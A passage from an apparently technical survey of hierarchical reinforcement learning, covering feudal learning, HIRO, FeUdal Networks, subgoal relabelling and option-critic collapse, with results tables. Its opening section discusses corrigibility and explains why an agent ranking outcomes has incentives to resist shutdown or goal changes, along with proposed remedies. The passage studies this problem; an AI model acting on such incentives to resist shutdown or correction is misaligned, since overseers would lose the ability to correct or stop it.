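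Researchers often define corrigibility by a set of conditions from Soares and colleagues, as Nayebi (2026) does. *Simplifying Corrigibility* lists five from their 2015 paper:

1. The agent shuts down when people properly ask it to.
2. It doesn't try to prevent its own shutdown.
3. It doesn't try to cause its own shutdown.
4. It doesn't create new agents that lack corrigibility.
5. Otherwise, it pursues some goal.

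The post argues that only the second condition is "anti-natural", meaning that designers can't simply write it into a ranking of final outcomes. An agent will usually get more of whatever it ranks highest by staying on and keeping its present goal, so the ranking gives it a reason to resist being shut down or having that goal changed.

The post treats the fourth condition, which concerns subagents, as an ordinary safety problem. Creating an AI system that refuses to shut down would be disastrous, as would starting a nuclear war or removing the oxygen from the atmosphere. Designers can make the agent rank all such outcomes low by giving it a general preference for results that are close to the present state and easy to reverse. If this works, researchers can work on general safety and corrigibility separately, and the corrigibility problem becomes smaller.

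The post concedes that nobody has a ready method for measuring impact this way. One reader asked how the physical state of the world in a hundred years could show whether somebody had been manipulated in 2032. The author replied that the right tools don't exist yet, and that the plan was to use low-impact behaviour to avoid manipulation in the short term while people worked on fuller alignment.

In a layered system, a top-level agent has its own reasons to want obedient subagents, but they would obey that agent. People gain from this only if the top-level agent also accepts correction, so the second condition applies here too. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) addresses that condition with a way to convert nearly any goal into a corrigible version without sacrificing performance. The method relies on predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could block changes to its goal without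 penalty.

### A theory in which the whole and its parts are both agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that alignment research lacks the mathematics for such questions. A company consists of departments, which consist of people, and it can be useful to treat the company, each department and each person as an agent. Kulveit counts a group as an agent if attributing beliefs and aims to it helps predict what it does. This works for a company, but probably not for a crowd in a shopping centre.

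Kulveit wants a theory that meets three requirements:

- The whole and its parts are the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent.
- It can describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains agency at its members' expense.
- Its objects have something like goals and beliefs.

The post is an edited conversation with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, which suggested most of the existing theories to compare.

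| Theory | What it can represent | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory | Preferences and strategies | Players and coalitions are usually different types of object |
| Mechanism design, the study of rules that shape incentives | Incentives across several layers | Agents and mechanisms are different types of object |
| Hierarchical Markov decision processes | Nested decisions | They describe actions and policies better than beliefs and goals |
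| Cartesian frames, developed by Garrabrant | Actions | They are less suited to beliefs and goals |

MAXQ illustrates the third row. Each of its subtasks is a decision problem like the one above it, so MAXQ nearly meets the first requirement. But the Exit subtask has no beliefs about the root task and cannot represent a disagreement with it. Kulveit sees more promise in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that represents perception and action as changes in belief. Active inference uses roughly the same type of object at every level, and information passes both up and down.

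One reader doubted that a single formalism was the right aim, since economists and psychologists use mathematics for parts of a system and combine many tools to understand the whole. The reader also asked whether the alignment of the agents at the top was still the important question. Kulveit answered that the whole needn't be more powerful than its parts. For example, a university's Tea Appreciation Society has less power to act than the students who belong to it.

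Kulveit would eventually like the theory to express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. Some people, for example, suppress desires that conflict with their main aims, while others look for ways to satisfy more of them. Wentworth and Lorell's limits concern how the parts of a system should treat one another, so such a theory would also have to cover how the whole should treat them.

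## Manager and worker networks that learn to set and follow subgoals

Wentworth and Lorell would have every subgoal carry some of the limits of the goal above it. Feudal learning, an older method, does nearly the opposite. The upper layer, called the manager, gives the lower layer, called the worker, a subgoal and a reward for reaching it, but no information about what the subgoal is for. Through trial and reward, the manager learns which subgoals to set and the worker learns how to reach them. In the later feudal systems, the programmer mainly decides what form the subgoals take, rather than defining each subtask by hand as in MAXQ.

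### The two rules of feudal learning

Dayan and Hinton (1992), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, modelled their system on a feudal estate, where each lord has absolute power over the people directly below. It follows two rules:

- **Reward hiding:** A manager rewards its worker for reaching the subgoal, even if the subgoal was a mistake. A worker that misses the subgoal gets no reward, even if its actions happened to complete the manager's own task.
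- **Information hiding:** Each level sees only as much detail as its own choices require. A worker doesn't see the task that its manager received, and the level above the manager doesn't see how the manager divided that task.

The first rule, reward hiding, helps because managers choose badly early in training. If the worker's reward depended on the whole task, it would learn little until the whole system happened to succeed. Under reward hiding, the worker can learn to reach subgoals before any level has completed the main task. The second rule reduces the number of situations each level has to learn about.

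Dayan and Hinton tested the system on a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a hidden goal. They divided the maze into quarters, then kept dividing each quarter down to single squares. A manager could send the level below to a neighbouring region or have it search the current one. The manager learned from the result only if the levels below had done what it ordered.

At first the system learned more slowly than flat Q-learning because it wasted many moves on impossible commands, but later it learned much faster. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the system was slow to stop searching the old location, but then found the new one quickly because its lower levels had already learned to navigate. The comparison is rough because they did little to tune either method.

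The rules also have drawbacks. The worker must learn every subgoal its manager might set, including useless ones. It also can't make up for a bad subgoal by ignoring it, as Andre and Russell's mail robot did when it stayed in the mail room despite its navigation orders. Reward hiding therefore reduces what is lost when the worker carries out a subgoal, but doesn't correct anything lost when the manager chooses one.

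Dayan and Hinton were more concerned about information hiding. If a wall runs through one of the regions, whether the robot can leave to the east depends on which side of the wall it is on, but the manager observes only which region the robot is in. The Markov property then fails at the manager's level, which can make the task impossible to solve.

### Subgoals as changes of position

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to neural networks that control a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. In their system, HIRO, the manager sets a new subgoal after a fixed number of steps, and the worker controls the leg joints at every step.

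A subgoal in HIRO is a desired change in the robot's position, including the height and orientation of its body and the angles of its joints. If s is the present position and g is the subgoal, the target is s + g. After each step, which takes the robot to s′, the worker receives a reward of minus the remaining distance:

r = −‖s + g − s′‖

In the two floor coordinates alone, an ant at (2, 1) with a subgoal of (4, 3) has its target at (6, 4). A step to (3, 1) leaves it 3 units short in each direction, so the reward is −√18, or about −4.2. HIRO then changes the subgoal to (3, 3), which keeps the target at (6, 4).

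The worker in HIRO receives more reward at every step for being near its subgoal, much like the agent in the three-state example that stayed at its subgoal forever. HIRO's worker can't get stuck that way because the manager replaces the subgoal on a fixed schedule. The manager receives only the reward for the actual task, so it gains no reward by repeatedly sending the worker to a place that doesn't help.

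The distance reward also lets the worker learn before it has reached any subgoal and before the manager has learned to set useful ones.

### Relabelling old subgoals

Training on stored experience takes far fewer trials than discarding each attempt after use. HIRO trains its manager on stored records of the starting state, the subgoal, the worker's actions, the total task reward and the end state. But the worker keeps learning, so the same subgoal may later lead to a different state, which makes the old record inaccurate training data for the manager.

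HIRO's solution is to change the recorded subgoal. It looks for one that would make the current worker take the recorded actions, and leaves the actions, reward and end state unchanged.

In one example, the manager of a robot on a straight track set a subgoal of 8 metres forward, to last two steps. At that time, the worker covered a quarter of the remaining distance at each step, so it moved 2 metres and then 1.5, for a total of 3.5. The worker has since learned to cover half of the remaining distance at each step.

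For each candidate subgoal, HIRO calculates what the current worker would do from each recorded position, here 0 and then 2 metres. It then adds up the squared differences between these actions and the recorded ones.

| Candidate subgoal | Present worker's actions | Sum of squared differences from 2 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m (the original) | 4, then 3 | 6.25 |
| 6 m | 3, then 2 | 1.25 |
| 4.5 m | 2.25, then 1.25 | 0.125 |
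| 3.5 m (the distance covered) | 1.75, then 0.75 | 0.625 |

HIRO would replace the original 8-metre subgoal with one of 4.5 metres. With the new subgoal, the present worker would cover about 3.4 metres, close to the recorded 3.5. With the original, it would cover 6. If the record were left unchanged, the manager would learn that it has to set a subgoal of 8 metres to get 3.5 metres of movement, which is no longer true.

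The real system compares ten candidates: the original subgoal, the actual change in position, and eight random ones around that change. The best of the ten may still be a poor match, so the correction is approximate.

Nachum and colleagues also tried keeping the original subgoal and weighting each record by how likely the current worker would be to repeat the actions. In the example, if the worker adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre to each action, the record would get a weight of about 0.04. This method is correct on average, but the weights vary so much that it worked badly in practice.

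A simpler method, hindsight relabelling, always replaces the manager's subgoal with the place the worker reached, so the new subgoal in the example would be 3.5 metres. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compares the two methods on an ant maze. Both sped up learning, and HIRO's relabelling did better than hindsight relabelling.

*Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) points out a gap in HIRO's method. Once the recorded subgoal is 4.5 metres, the record no longer provides direct evidence about a subgoal of 8 metres. The manager still has to estimate what would happen if it set an 8-metre subgoal now, because it may set one again.

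### The ant results of 2018

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on four tasks. In Ant Gather, the ant collects apples and avoids bombs. In Ant Maze, it walks round a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, a movable block lies in its path. Walking straight ahead jams the block there, so the ant has to go round and push it aside. In Ant Fall, it has to push a block into a chasm and walk across.

The table gives the average score over ten training runs, using the best policy found within 10 million steps. For the last three tasks, success meant finishing within 5 units of the target, in corridors 8 units wide.

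| Method | Gather (apples minus bombs) | Maze | Push | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| FeUdal Networks, in a version rebuilt for the comparison | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SNN4HRL, which learns a set of skills before the task | 1.92 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| VIME, which rewards exploration and has no layers | 1.42 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

These were striking results in 2018, and HIRO has been a standard point of comparison since. A version without layers made almost no progress. Without relabelling, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks but noticeably worse in Ant Push and Ant Fall.

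The researchers also tried to avoid the problem of a changing worker by training the worker first and then freezing it. This version beat the full system in Ant Gather, where the same kind of movement works everywhere, which suggests that relabelling doesn't fully correct for changes in the worker. In the harder navigation tasks, freezing the worker made the results worse because the worker could no longer learn the movements that later parts of the task required.

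### Subgoals as directions

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) introduced the FeUdal Networks in the table, which were designed for Atari games and three-dimensional mazes. In these settings, the system receives images instead of coordinates. The manager learns to turn each image into a list of numbers and gives the worker a direction in which those numbers should change.

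The worker's reward for following a subgoal is the cosine of the angle between the requested direction and the actual change. If the manager asks for a change along (1, 0) and the worker produces (3, 4), the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. A change of (0.3, 0.4) also scores 0.6, so the manager can't use this interface to specify how far to go.

Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions as subgoals because a worker can shift the state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary state. The same direction can also be useful in many situations. In a submarine game, for example, one subgoal could mean "go up for air" wherever the submarine is.

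"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" trains the manager and worker separately. The manager learns to favour directions in state space that were followed by more reward than expected. If the whole network learned from the task reward together, the subgoals would become internal signals with no particular meaning. Options learned that way similarly often collapse into one option that does the whole task.

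FeUdal Networks also relax reward hiding by giving the worker the task reward plus α times the reward for following the subgoal, where the designer chooses α. A worker with a small α can depart from a bad subgoal when the task reward favours something else, but the manager then learns less from the worker's behaviour about what the subgoal does.

Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning, the paper that introduced HIRO, added the main features of FeUdal Networks to its own system because the original code wasn't available. With directional rewards alone, this version solved Ant Maze 16 per cent of the time, so the zeros in the ant table don't show that directions are a bad interface. With a learned representation alone, it never solved the maze. A learned representation changes during training, so the manager and worker both have to learn with subgoals whose meaning keeps shifting.

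### How much a learned representation can lose

HIRO avoids this difficulty by using positions directly, but this is impractical when the robot sees only camera images, because the manager would have to produce a whole target image. The same four researchers therefore looked for a shorter, learned description that would lose little value. The simplest case of their bound on the loss at the interface assumes a new subgoal at every step, but they also prove a version for subgoals that last c steps.

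The bound involves two learned functions. The first, f, turns a state into a short list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point. The second, φ, assigns a point to each possible behaviour π from each state s. Together they predict where the behaviour leads:

K(s′ | s, π) ∝ ρ(s′) exp(−D(f(s′), φ(s, π)))

Here D is a distance and ρ(s′) is how common the state s′ is overall. The prediction K gives a high probability to common states whose points are close to φ(s, π).

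Suppose these predictions are accurate for every behaviour from every state. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take the best possible controller, and at each decision note which behaviour it would use for the next c steps.
2. Have the manager send the point that φ assigns to that behaviour.
3. The worker looks for the behaviour whose results best match K. The original behaviour already matches K closely, and the worker's choice matches it at least as well.
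4. Two sets of results that are both close to K must be close to each other, so the worker visits nearly the same states as the best controller would.
5. The small differences build up over later decisions, but discounting limits their total effect.

The best manager does at least as well as this imitator, so the loss at the interface has an upper limit:

V* − V_I ≤ 2γR ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᶜ))

R is the largest absolute reward, and ε limits the difference between the two sets of results. To guarantee a given ε, the average prediction error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, must be at most ε²/8.

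With HIRO's discount rate of 0.99 and subgoals that last 10 steps, the bound is about 2,071Rε. No policy can be more than 200R worse than another at that rate, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.097. This requires a prediction error below about 0.0012, which is hard for a neural network to achieve, especially since it must hold for the worst state and behaviour.

In practice, the researchers train f and φ on states and actions that the robot has already tried, which may not include the worst case. The proof also assumes that the manager chooses the best subgoals and that the worker perfectly maximises a modified reward, which depends on distance, how common each state is, and how likely the worker's behaviour is to reach it. The bound therefore covers the loss at the interface between manager and worker, but not the loss from the manager's choice of subgoals or the worker's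 execution.

The method built on this theory worked well in simulation. In the ant maze, it learned a two-dimensional description that closely matched the ant's position on the floor, even when that position was available only through a small overhead image. On all but the simplest tasks, this was the only learned description that performed nearly as well as the true coordinates. When the ant had to push a block through the maze, the description depended more on the block's position than on the ant's, which suited a reward based mainly on the block.

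A description can also suit the manager but not the worker. In *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026), one kind of representation captured the distance to each goal very well, which is what a manager needs to judge progress. But workers given subgoals in this form succeeded much less often than workers whose representation kept the information needed to choose an action.

### Subgoals the worker cannot reach

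A manager can specify a subgoal precisely even when the worker can't reach it, for example because a wall is in the way. Hindsight relabelling can hide this mistake. If the worker gets stuck halfway, relabelling replaces the original subgoal in the record with the halfway point, so the attempt counts as a success. The manager never receives a record of the failure, so it may keep choosing the same spot.

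Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Strict Subgoal Execution*, make failure costly to the manager instead. Their system covers the map with a grid of landmarks. When the manager picks a subgoal, a planner finds the shortest route through the landmarks, and the worker heads for each in turn. The system then stores one of these results:

- If the worker reaches the subgoal, the record contains the reward collected on the way, and the episode continues.
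- If it fails, the record contains a reward of zero and the episode ends, so the manager also loses everything it could have earned later.
- After a failure, a second record gives credit for the last landmark that the worker did reach, as if that had been the subgoal.

The third kind still uses a form of relabelling, but the failure remains on record beside it.

The planner also learns from failures. If five times the failure rate at a landmark is greater than 1, the planner multiplies the distance to that landmark by that number. A landmark where 40 per cent of attempts fail therefore counts as twice as far away, and the planner takes a detour if a reasonable one exists.

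Punishing every failure can make the manager too cautious, especially early on, when the worker fails at almost everything. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a separate rule for exploration, which picks the final goal, the manager's preferred subgoal or a rarely visited area, each a third of the time. Training begins with this rule alone, and its share gradually falls to about a fifth.

The system was tested on nine simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. It had the highest success rate on every task, though some other methods also did well in the simpler mazes. The difference was largest in tasks with several stages. In one, the ant has to collect two keys before going to the goal, without being told where to go first. The other methods largely failed, while the new system learned the task using three subgoals, one for each key and one for the goal.

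The system didn't learn this task at all when the researchers replaced their treatment of failures with either hindsight relabelling or an ordinary store of experience. This is good evidence that the landmarks and the exploration rule were not enough there without the records of failure.

The method assumes that the designer knows the space of possible subgoals, such as the dimensions of the map. It also changes the manager's objective during training by penalizing missed subgoals, which the original task does not do. A robot that stops just short of a subgoal might still go on to succeed at the task, but the penalty trains the manager to choose subgoals the worker can reach reliably, even if this means missing some of those successes.

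### Subgoals with unpredictable results

A reachable subgoal may still be a poor choice if the worker reaches it only some of the time. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can reach both a narrow doorway and a nearby junction, where the junction is the safer choice. The problem is worse during training, because the worker's abilities keep changing and the manager's experience goes out of date.

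Stable Subgoal Selection (S3) trains an extra network to predict where the worker will be when its time for a subgoal runs out. The network can predict several outcomes, each with its own probability and spread. S3 then penalizes the manager in proportion to the total variance of the prediction.

Suppose the robot ends up 2 metres beyond the doorway half the time and gets stuck 2 metres short of it otherwise. If each outcome has a variance of 0.1 around its own average, the total variance is 0.1 + 2² = 4.1. If the robot always reaches the junction with that same variance, the total is 0.1. A model that predicts only the average position would place the robot in the doorway, where it never ends up.

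Srivastava and Jerath added S3 to HRAC, a system that already restricts the manager to nearby subgoals. They compared the combination with HRAC alone and with HIRO, using five runs of 5 million steps. The table gives the average success rate and its standard error in percentage points.

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4 ± 5.4 | 5.9 ± 5.9 | 0 |
| Ant Push | 18.6 ± 10.7 | 13.4 ± 10.1 | 18.0 ± 18.0 |
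| Ant Maze | 82.7 ± 2.4 | 79.0 ± 6.7 | 83.2 ± 3.9 |

S3 clearly helped only in Ant Fall, where the ant can't undo a badly placed block or a slip off the bridge. The differences in Ant Push are much smaller than the errors, and in Ant Maze the methods are about equal. HIRO's scores are far below the 66 per cent in Ant Fall and 92 per cent in Ant Push that its designers reported, but they trained it for twice as long and counted the best policy found, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

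A penalty for uncertainty could encourage the manager to choose subgoals that are predictable but useless, such as staying still. Srivastava and Jerath keep the penalty small compared with the task reward to prevent this. As training went on in Ant Push, the worker's predicted end positions gathered closer to the subgoal and moved away from the area where a push would jam the block.

They also designed the penalty as a change in potential, the form that Ng and colleagues proved doesn't change the best policy. In S3's algorithm, the manager loses reward immediately for an uncertain subgoal and gets the same amount back after the next one. But Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't directly apply, because the potential depends on the previous subgoal as well as the state, and the manager observes only the state. The manager can't fully connect the returned reward with the choice that led to it,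 so it may learn to avoid uncertain subgoals even when one of them is the best choice.

### Subgoals held too long or too briefly

HIRO and S3 both replace subgoals after a fixed number of steps. If the interval is too short, the manager has to make nearly as many decisions as a controller without layers. If it is too long, the worker may keep pursuing a subgoal that no longer makes sense. When the designer fixes the interval, the resulting loss comes from the interface between manager and worker, because the manager cannot end a subgoal early.

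Srivastava and Jerath tried intervals of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps in Ant Maze. The ant finished fastest with an interval of 10. Learning was similar at 20, but training became unstable at 50 and 100.

In *When to Re-Plan*, Chadha (2026) studied the same choice in a reasoning network, which has no robot or outside world to act on. The network solves coloured-grid puzzles by updating its internal state many times before it answers. One part updates slowly and another quickly. Chadha had the slow part send the fast part a direction, as in FeUdal Networks, and varied how many updates each direction lasted. The table gives the network's error on its training puzzles.

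| How long each subgoal lasts | Error |
|---|---|
| No subgoals | 1.640 |
| 1 update | 1.674 |
| 2 updates | 1.638 |
| 3 updates | 1.544 |
| 3 updates, average of five runs | 1.595 |
| 4 updates, average of five runs | 1.601 |

From 3 to 8 updates, the error in single runs stayed between 1.544 and 1.590. Chadha concludes that replacing a subgoal too soon does more harm than keeping it too long.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. Repeated runs with 3 updates had a standard deviation of 0.045 and ranged from 1.540 to 1.662, so at least one did worse than the network without subgoals. The difference between having no subgoals and replacing them at every update is only 0.034, which could be due to chance. On a separate set of puzzles, subgoals reduced the error only from 2.316 to 2.308.

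Chadha also varied how strongly training pushed the fast part to follow its subgoals. With each subgoal lasting 4 updates, doubling the best strength removed almost all of the benefit. In a separate experiment at the doubled strength, the error was 1.227 without subgoals, 1.230 with random directions and 1.327 with learned ones. Each figure comes from one run, but the results suggest that the network could ignore random directions, while learned ones interfered with solving the puzzle. Choosing α in FeUdal Networks involves the same trade-off.

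How long a subgoal should last also depends on what guides the worker during that time. In Hwang and colleagues' system, a subgoal lasts until the worker reaches it or fails, and one subgoal can take the ant across an entire maze. This is far longer than the intervals that made S3 unstable, but the ant follows a series of landmarks, so it never has to find its own way to a distant target.

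## The option-critic, which learns its subtasks from the top-level reward alone

The feudal systems reward a worker for reaching its subgoals, but the option-critic has no subgoals, and every part of it learns from the top-level reward. The designer decides only how many options it should have. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) showed that an agent could learn options this way about as quickly as an agent without layers could learn the same task. But the options tend to shrink during training until each lasts a single step, so the agent can still do the task but no longer divides it into parts.

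### The two gradients

Any option can start in any state, and its stopping rule gives a probability β of ending it after each step. The upper policy, the options' own policies and their stopping rules all improve together, using three values that the agent estimates from experience:

- Q(s, o, a) is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s while option o is running.
- Q(s, o) is the average of Q(s, o, a) over the actions that o might take.
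- V(s) is the total reward expected if the upper policy chooses an option afresh in s.

These values include the reward that comes after the option stops. A gradient is the direction in which to change a policy's parameters so that the total reward rises fastest. For the policy inside an option, with parameters θ, it is

Σ μ(s, o) Σ ∂π(a | s, o)/∂θ · Q(s, o, a)

The first sum covers all states and options, and the second covers all actions. π(a | s, o) is the probability that option o takes action a in state s, and μ gives more weight to state-option pairs that occur often and early. Training therefore makes an action more likely if it leads to more total reward than the alternatives. As with Parr and Russell's machines, an option for leaving the first room of the two-room maze could learn to use the better door.

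For the stopping rule, with parameters w, the gradient is

−Σ μ(s′, o) · ∂β(s′, o)/∂w · A(s′, o), where A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

Here s′ is the state the agent has just reached. The advantage, A, is the value of continuing the option minus the value of choosing again. When A is negative, training makes stopping more likely.

### Why the options shrink

If the upper policy always picks the option with the highest value, V(s) equals that value and no option can be worth more, so A is never above zero. Training therefore never lowers the probability of stopping. It raises that probability whenever another option looks even slightly better than the current one, and leaves it unchanged when the current option looks best. Value estimates fluctuate during training, so even a good option sometimes looks second best, and its stopping probability then goes up.

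Suppose the agent reaches a new square where continuing its option is worth 0.80 and another option is worth 0.84, so A = −0.04. The stopping probability is β = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and w starts at 0, so β is 0.5. At that point β changes by 0.25 for each unit of w. With a learning rate of 0.25, the update is

w = 0 − 0.25 × 0.25 × (−0.04) = 0.0025

This raises β only to about 0.5006, but a thousand updates with the same gap would raise it to about 0.87. If β were the same in every state, the option's average length would then fall from 2 steps to about 1.2.

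Bacon and colleagues expected this, since single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process. A long option earns no more reward than the same actions chosen one at a time, so training on the top-level reward does nothing to preserve it.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, prove the stronger result that training moves towards a rule that stops an option unless continuing is worth more than V. If the stopping rule and the upper policy use the same values, this condition never holds, and the agent behaves exactly as if every option stopped after every step. If the upper policy deliberately tries options whose value is uncertain, the learned stopping rule can block those trials. In the worst case, the resulting loss of reward grows in proportion to training time, whereas with options that always stop after one step, the loss grows roughly with the logarithm of training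 time.

### Experiments and the two kinds of collapse

Bacon and colleagues first tested the option-critic in a grid of four rooms. After 1,000 episodes, they moved the goal from a doorway to a random place in the lower right room. On average over 350 runs, the option-critic recovered faster than two methods without options. Its options were also more likely to stop near doorways than elsewhere, although the researchers had not given the agent any information that doorways were useful.

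The option-critic learned a nearly optimal set of options within 40 episodes of Pinball, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles. It also learned to play four Atari games and outscored DQN, a method without options, in three of them. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, an agent with two options used one mainly to go up and the other to go down.

But the Atari agents learned from more than the game reward, because Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage in the stopping gradient to keep the options from getting shorter. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) trained Atari agents without such a term, and the stopping probability quickly rose to 100 per cent. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) found that ordinary option-critic options in the four rooms lasted 1.46 steps on average after 5,000 episodes. After more than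 half of the stops, the agent chose the same option again.

In the other kind of collapse, one option does the whole task. *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic* (Kamat and Precup, 2020) reports this in simulated walking and running tasks, where one of two options soon took over almost completely. The paper argues that the stopping rule drops the weaker option before the agent has explored it properly. The stronger option then gets most of the practice and moves further ahead.

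### What the collapse costs

Neither kind of collapse has to reduce the top-level reward. If every option lasts one step, the upper policy can still produce the best behaviour as long as at least one option takes the right action in each state. A single option can also be the best policy for the whole task. The loss at the interface can therefore be zero in both cases.

The decomposition disappears. The upper layer either decides at every step, as a controller without layers would, or makes no real decisions. Planning gets no faster, and the agent has no separate skill for leaving a room that it could reuse in another task.

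Liu and Jing tested how much the length of options mattered by forcing every option to stop after one step. The agents had to cross the four rooms with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 1,000 steps. With ordinary option-critic training, the average number of steps fell from 962.5 with one option to 117.4 with eight. With forced stopping, it fell from 963.2 to 122.5, so the benefit of extra options did not come from their lasting longer.

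Having several options helped because each one learned badly. In the original settings, a single early update can raise the probability of an action that happens to look good from 25 per cent to over 99 per cent, after which the option almost never tries the alternatives. In one version of the test, where the agent sometimes jumped to a random square, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59 per cent of states, whether the agent had one option or eight. But all eight were stuck in only 3.9 per cent of states, so the upper policy usually had a usable option.

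When Liu and Jing made the agent take a random action 10 per cent of the time during training, it needed only 36.5 steps with a single option, even when tested without random actions. With eight options and the same training, it needed 85 steps. Most of the original shortfall therefore came from poor exploration, not from dividing the task.

Collapse can still hurt performance in practice. Kamat and Precup found that the option-critic stopped improving early in their walking and running tasks. They suspect that errors in its value estimates sometimes caused it to switch to the neglected option, which could make a walking robot lose its balance.

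### Charging for each switch

Harb and colleagues proposed a deliberation cost, a penalty η applied whenever an option stops. They argue that choosing an option takes computation, which the task reward doesn't account for. The penalty changes A to A + η in the stopping gradient. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.05 changes A from −0.04 to +0.01, so training now makes stopping less likely.

Longer options spread the charge over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ after each step, the average charge per step is (1 − γκ)η. With η = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the average is 0.02 for an option that always stops after one step (κ = 0) and about 0.002 for one with κ = 0.9.

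In *Amidar*, an Atari game played on a grid of paths, the charge produced options that lasted a long time and ended mainly at intersections, where the player has to choose a direction. The table gives final scores for the version that counts only the immediate charge.

| Charge η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.010 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
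| 0.020 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.030 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A moderate charge improved the score in all four games, so adding an aim that is not part of the top-level objective can still help an agent learn to pursue that objective. But the best charge depends on the size of the game's rewards, and the results were erratic. In a second version, which also counted future charges, the *Hero* score was 0 with a charge of 0.005 and 13,835 with a charge of 0.010.

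The penalty for switching options also makes an agent keep an option that is slightly worse than the best alternative. Shen and Henderson (2026), in *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, measured a similar trade-off in a language model. Each layer of the model contains 32 small networks called experts and uses four of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. If the experts don't all fit in the graphics processor's memory, the computer has to keep loading new ones. They therefore treated a set of 16 permitted experts as an option and penalized the model for changing the set.

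On a set of mathematics problems, the original model answered 71.5 per cent correctly and would have needed a new set for 58.6 per cent of tokens.

| Charge η | Correct answers | Tokens at which the set changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 64.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.03 | 58.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.04 | 55.0% | 1.2% |

Some of the loss in accuracy comes from limiting the model to 16 experts at a time. The differences between penalties are also uncertain, because each was tested in only one training run and the margin of error is almost 7 points. But loading experts takes time, so a penalty for it belongs in the top-level objective if the designer wants a fast model. In the four rooms, switching takes no extra time, so the penalty's only purpose is to keep the options long.

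### Rewarding options for being different

A deliberation cost makes options last longer, but it doesn't stop one option from doing everything. Diversity terms address this by rewarding differences between options. Kamat and Precup train the agent on

(1 − τ) × task reward + τ × diversity bonus

The bonus is high when the options would act differently in the same state, and τ sets its weight. With the bonus alone, one option still dominated in some tasks, so Kamat and Precup also replaced the stopping rule. Under the new rule, options stop where their behaviour differs more than usual, so that the upper policy can choose between distinct behaviours. Unlike the old rule, the new one is not designed to maximise reward.

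With both changes, the agent used its two options much more evenly and scored higher than the option-critic in the walking and running tasks. In the four rooms, it also recovered faster after the goal moved. But when rewards were rare, the bonus could lead the agent to put diversity before the task, so Kamat and Precup used only the new stopping rule in those experiments.

Other methods define useful differences between options in their own ways. *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) trains options to attend to different features of the state, which prevents the agent from using one option everywhere. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) favours options distinguishable by where they start and end. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) instead trains the stopping rule to produce options with a compact description.

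All of these methods add an aim that the top-level objective didn't contain. The designer no longer writes subgoals but still has to decide what makes a subtask good, such as being long, distinctive or easy to describe.

### Whether learned options now stay distinct

Researchers are still looking for a better objective. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) has the upper policy choose each option's length and adds a bonus for varying it, which discourages the policy from always choosing a length of one step.

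Ammoura and colleagues instead vary the deliberation cost from state to state. The cost equals the value of the current option minus that of the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. It therefore strongly discourages the agent from leaving an option that is clearly best, but doesn't discourage it from leaving one that is worse than an alternative. They also considered learning the cost from the task reward, but proved that this drives it to zero, because a cost can only reduce the total reward. They therefore had to train it towards the difference in value as a separate objective.

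They compared the methods in the four rooms, using ten training runs for each.

| Method | Average length of an option | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Option-critic with no charge | 1.46 | 26.6 |
| Fixed charge of 0.01 | 2.33 | 30.2 |
| Charge that falls the longer an option lasts | 27.28 | 68.7 |
| Charge based on the difference in value | 2.99 | 19.1 |

The longest options gave by far the longest routes, so length alone is a poor measure of a good option. In Pinball, after the goal moved, the new method succeeded in 52 per cent of the first ten episodes, compared with 18 per cent for a fixed charge. Results varied widely between runs. In the four rooms, the new method's options still lasted only about three steps, and Ammoura and colleagues found no evidence that the options had specialised in different parts of the task.

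*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of the field, calls a general solution to option collapse an open problem. Liu and Jing's results also show that options can differ without dividing the task usefully. Their eight options all failed in the same state about as rarely as six independent options would. But the differences they measured were in which states each option was stuck on a wrong action.

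## A quadrotor planner and tracker with a guaranteed error bound

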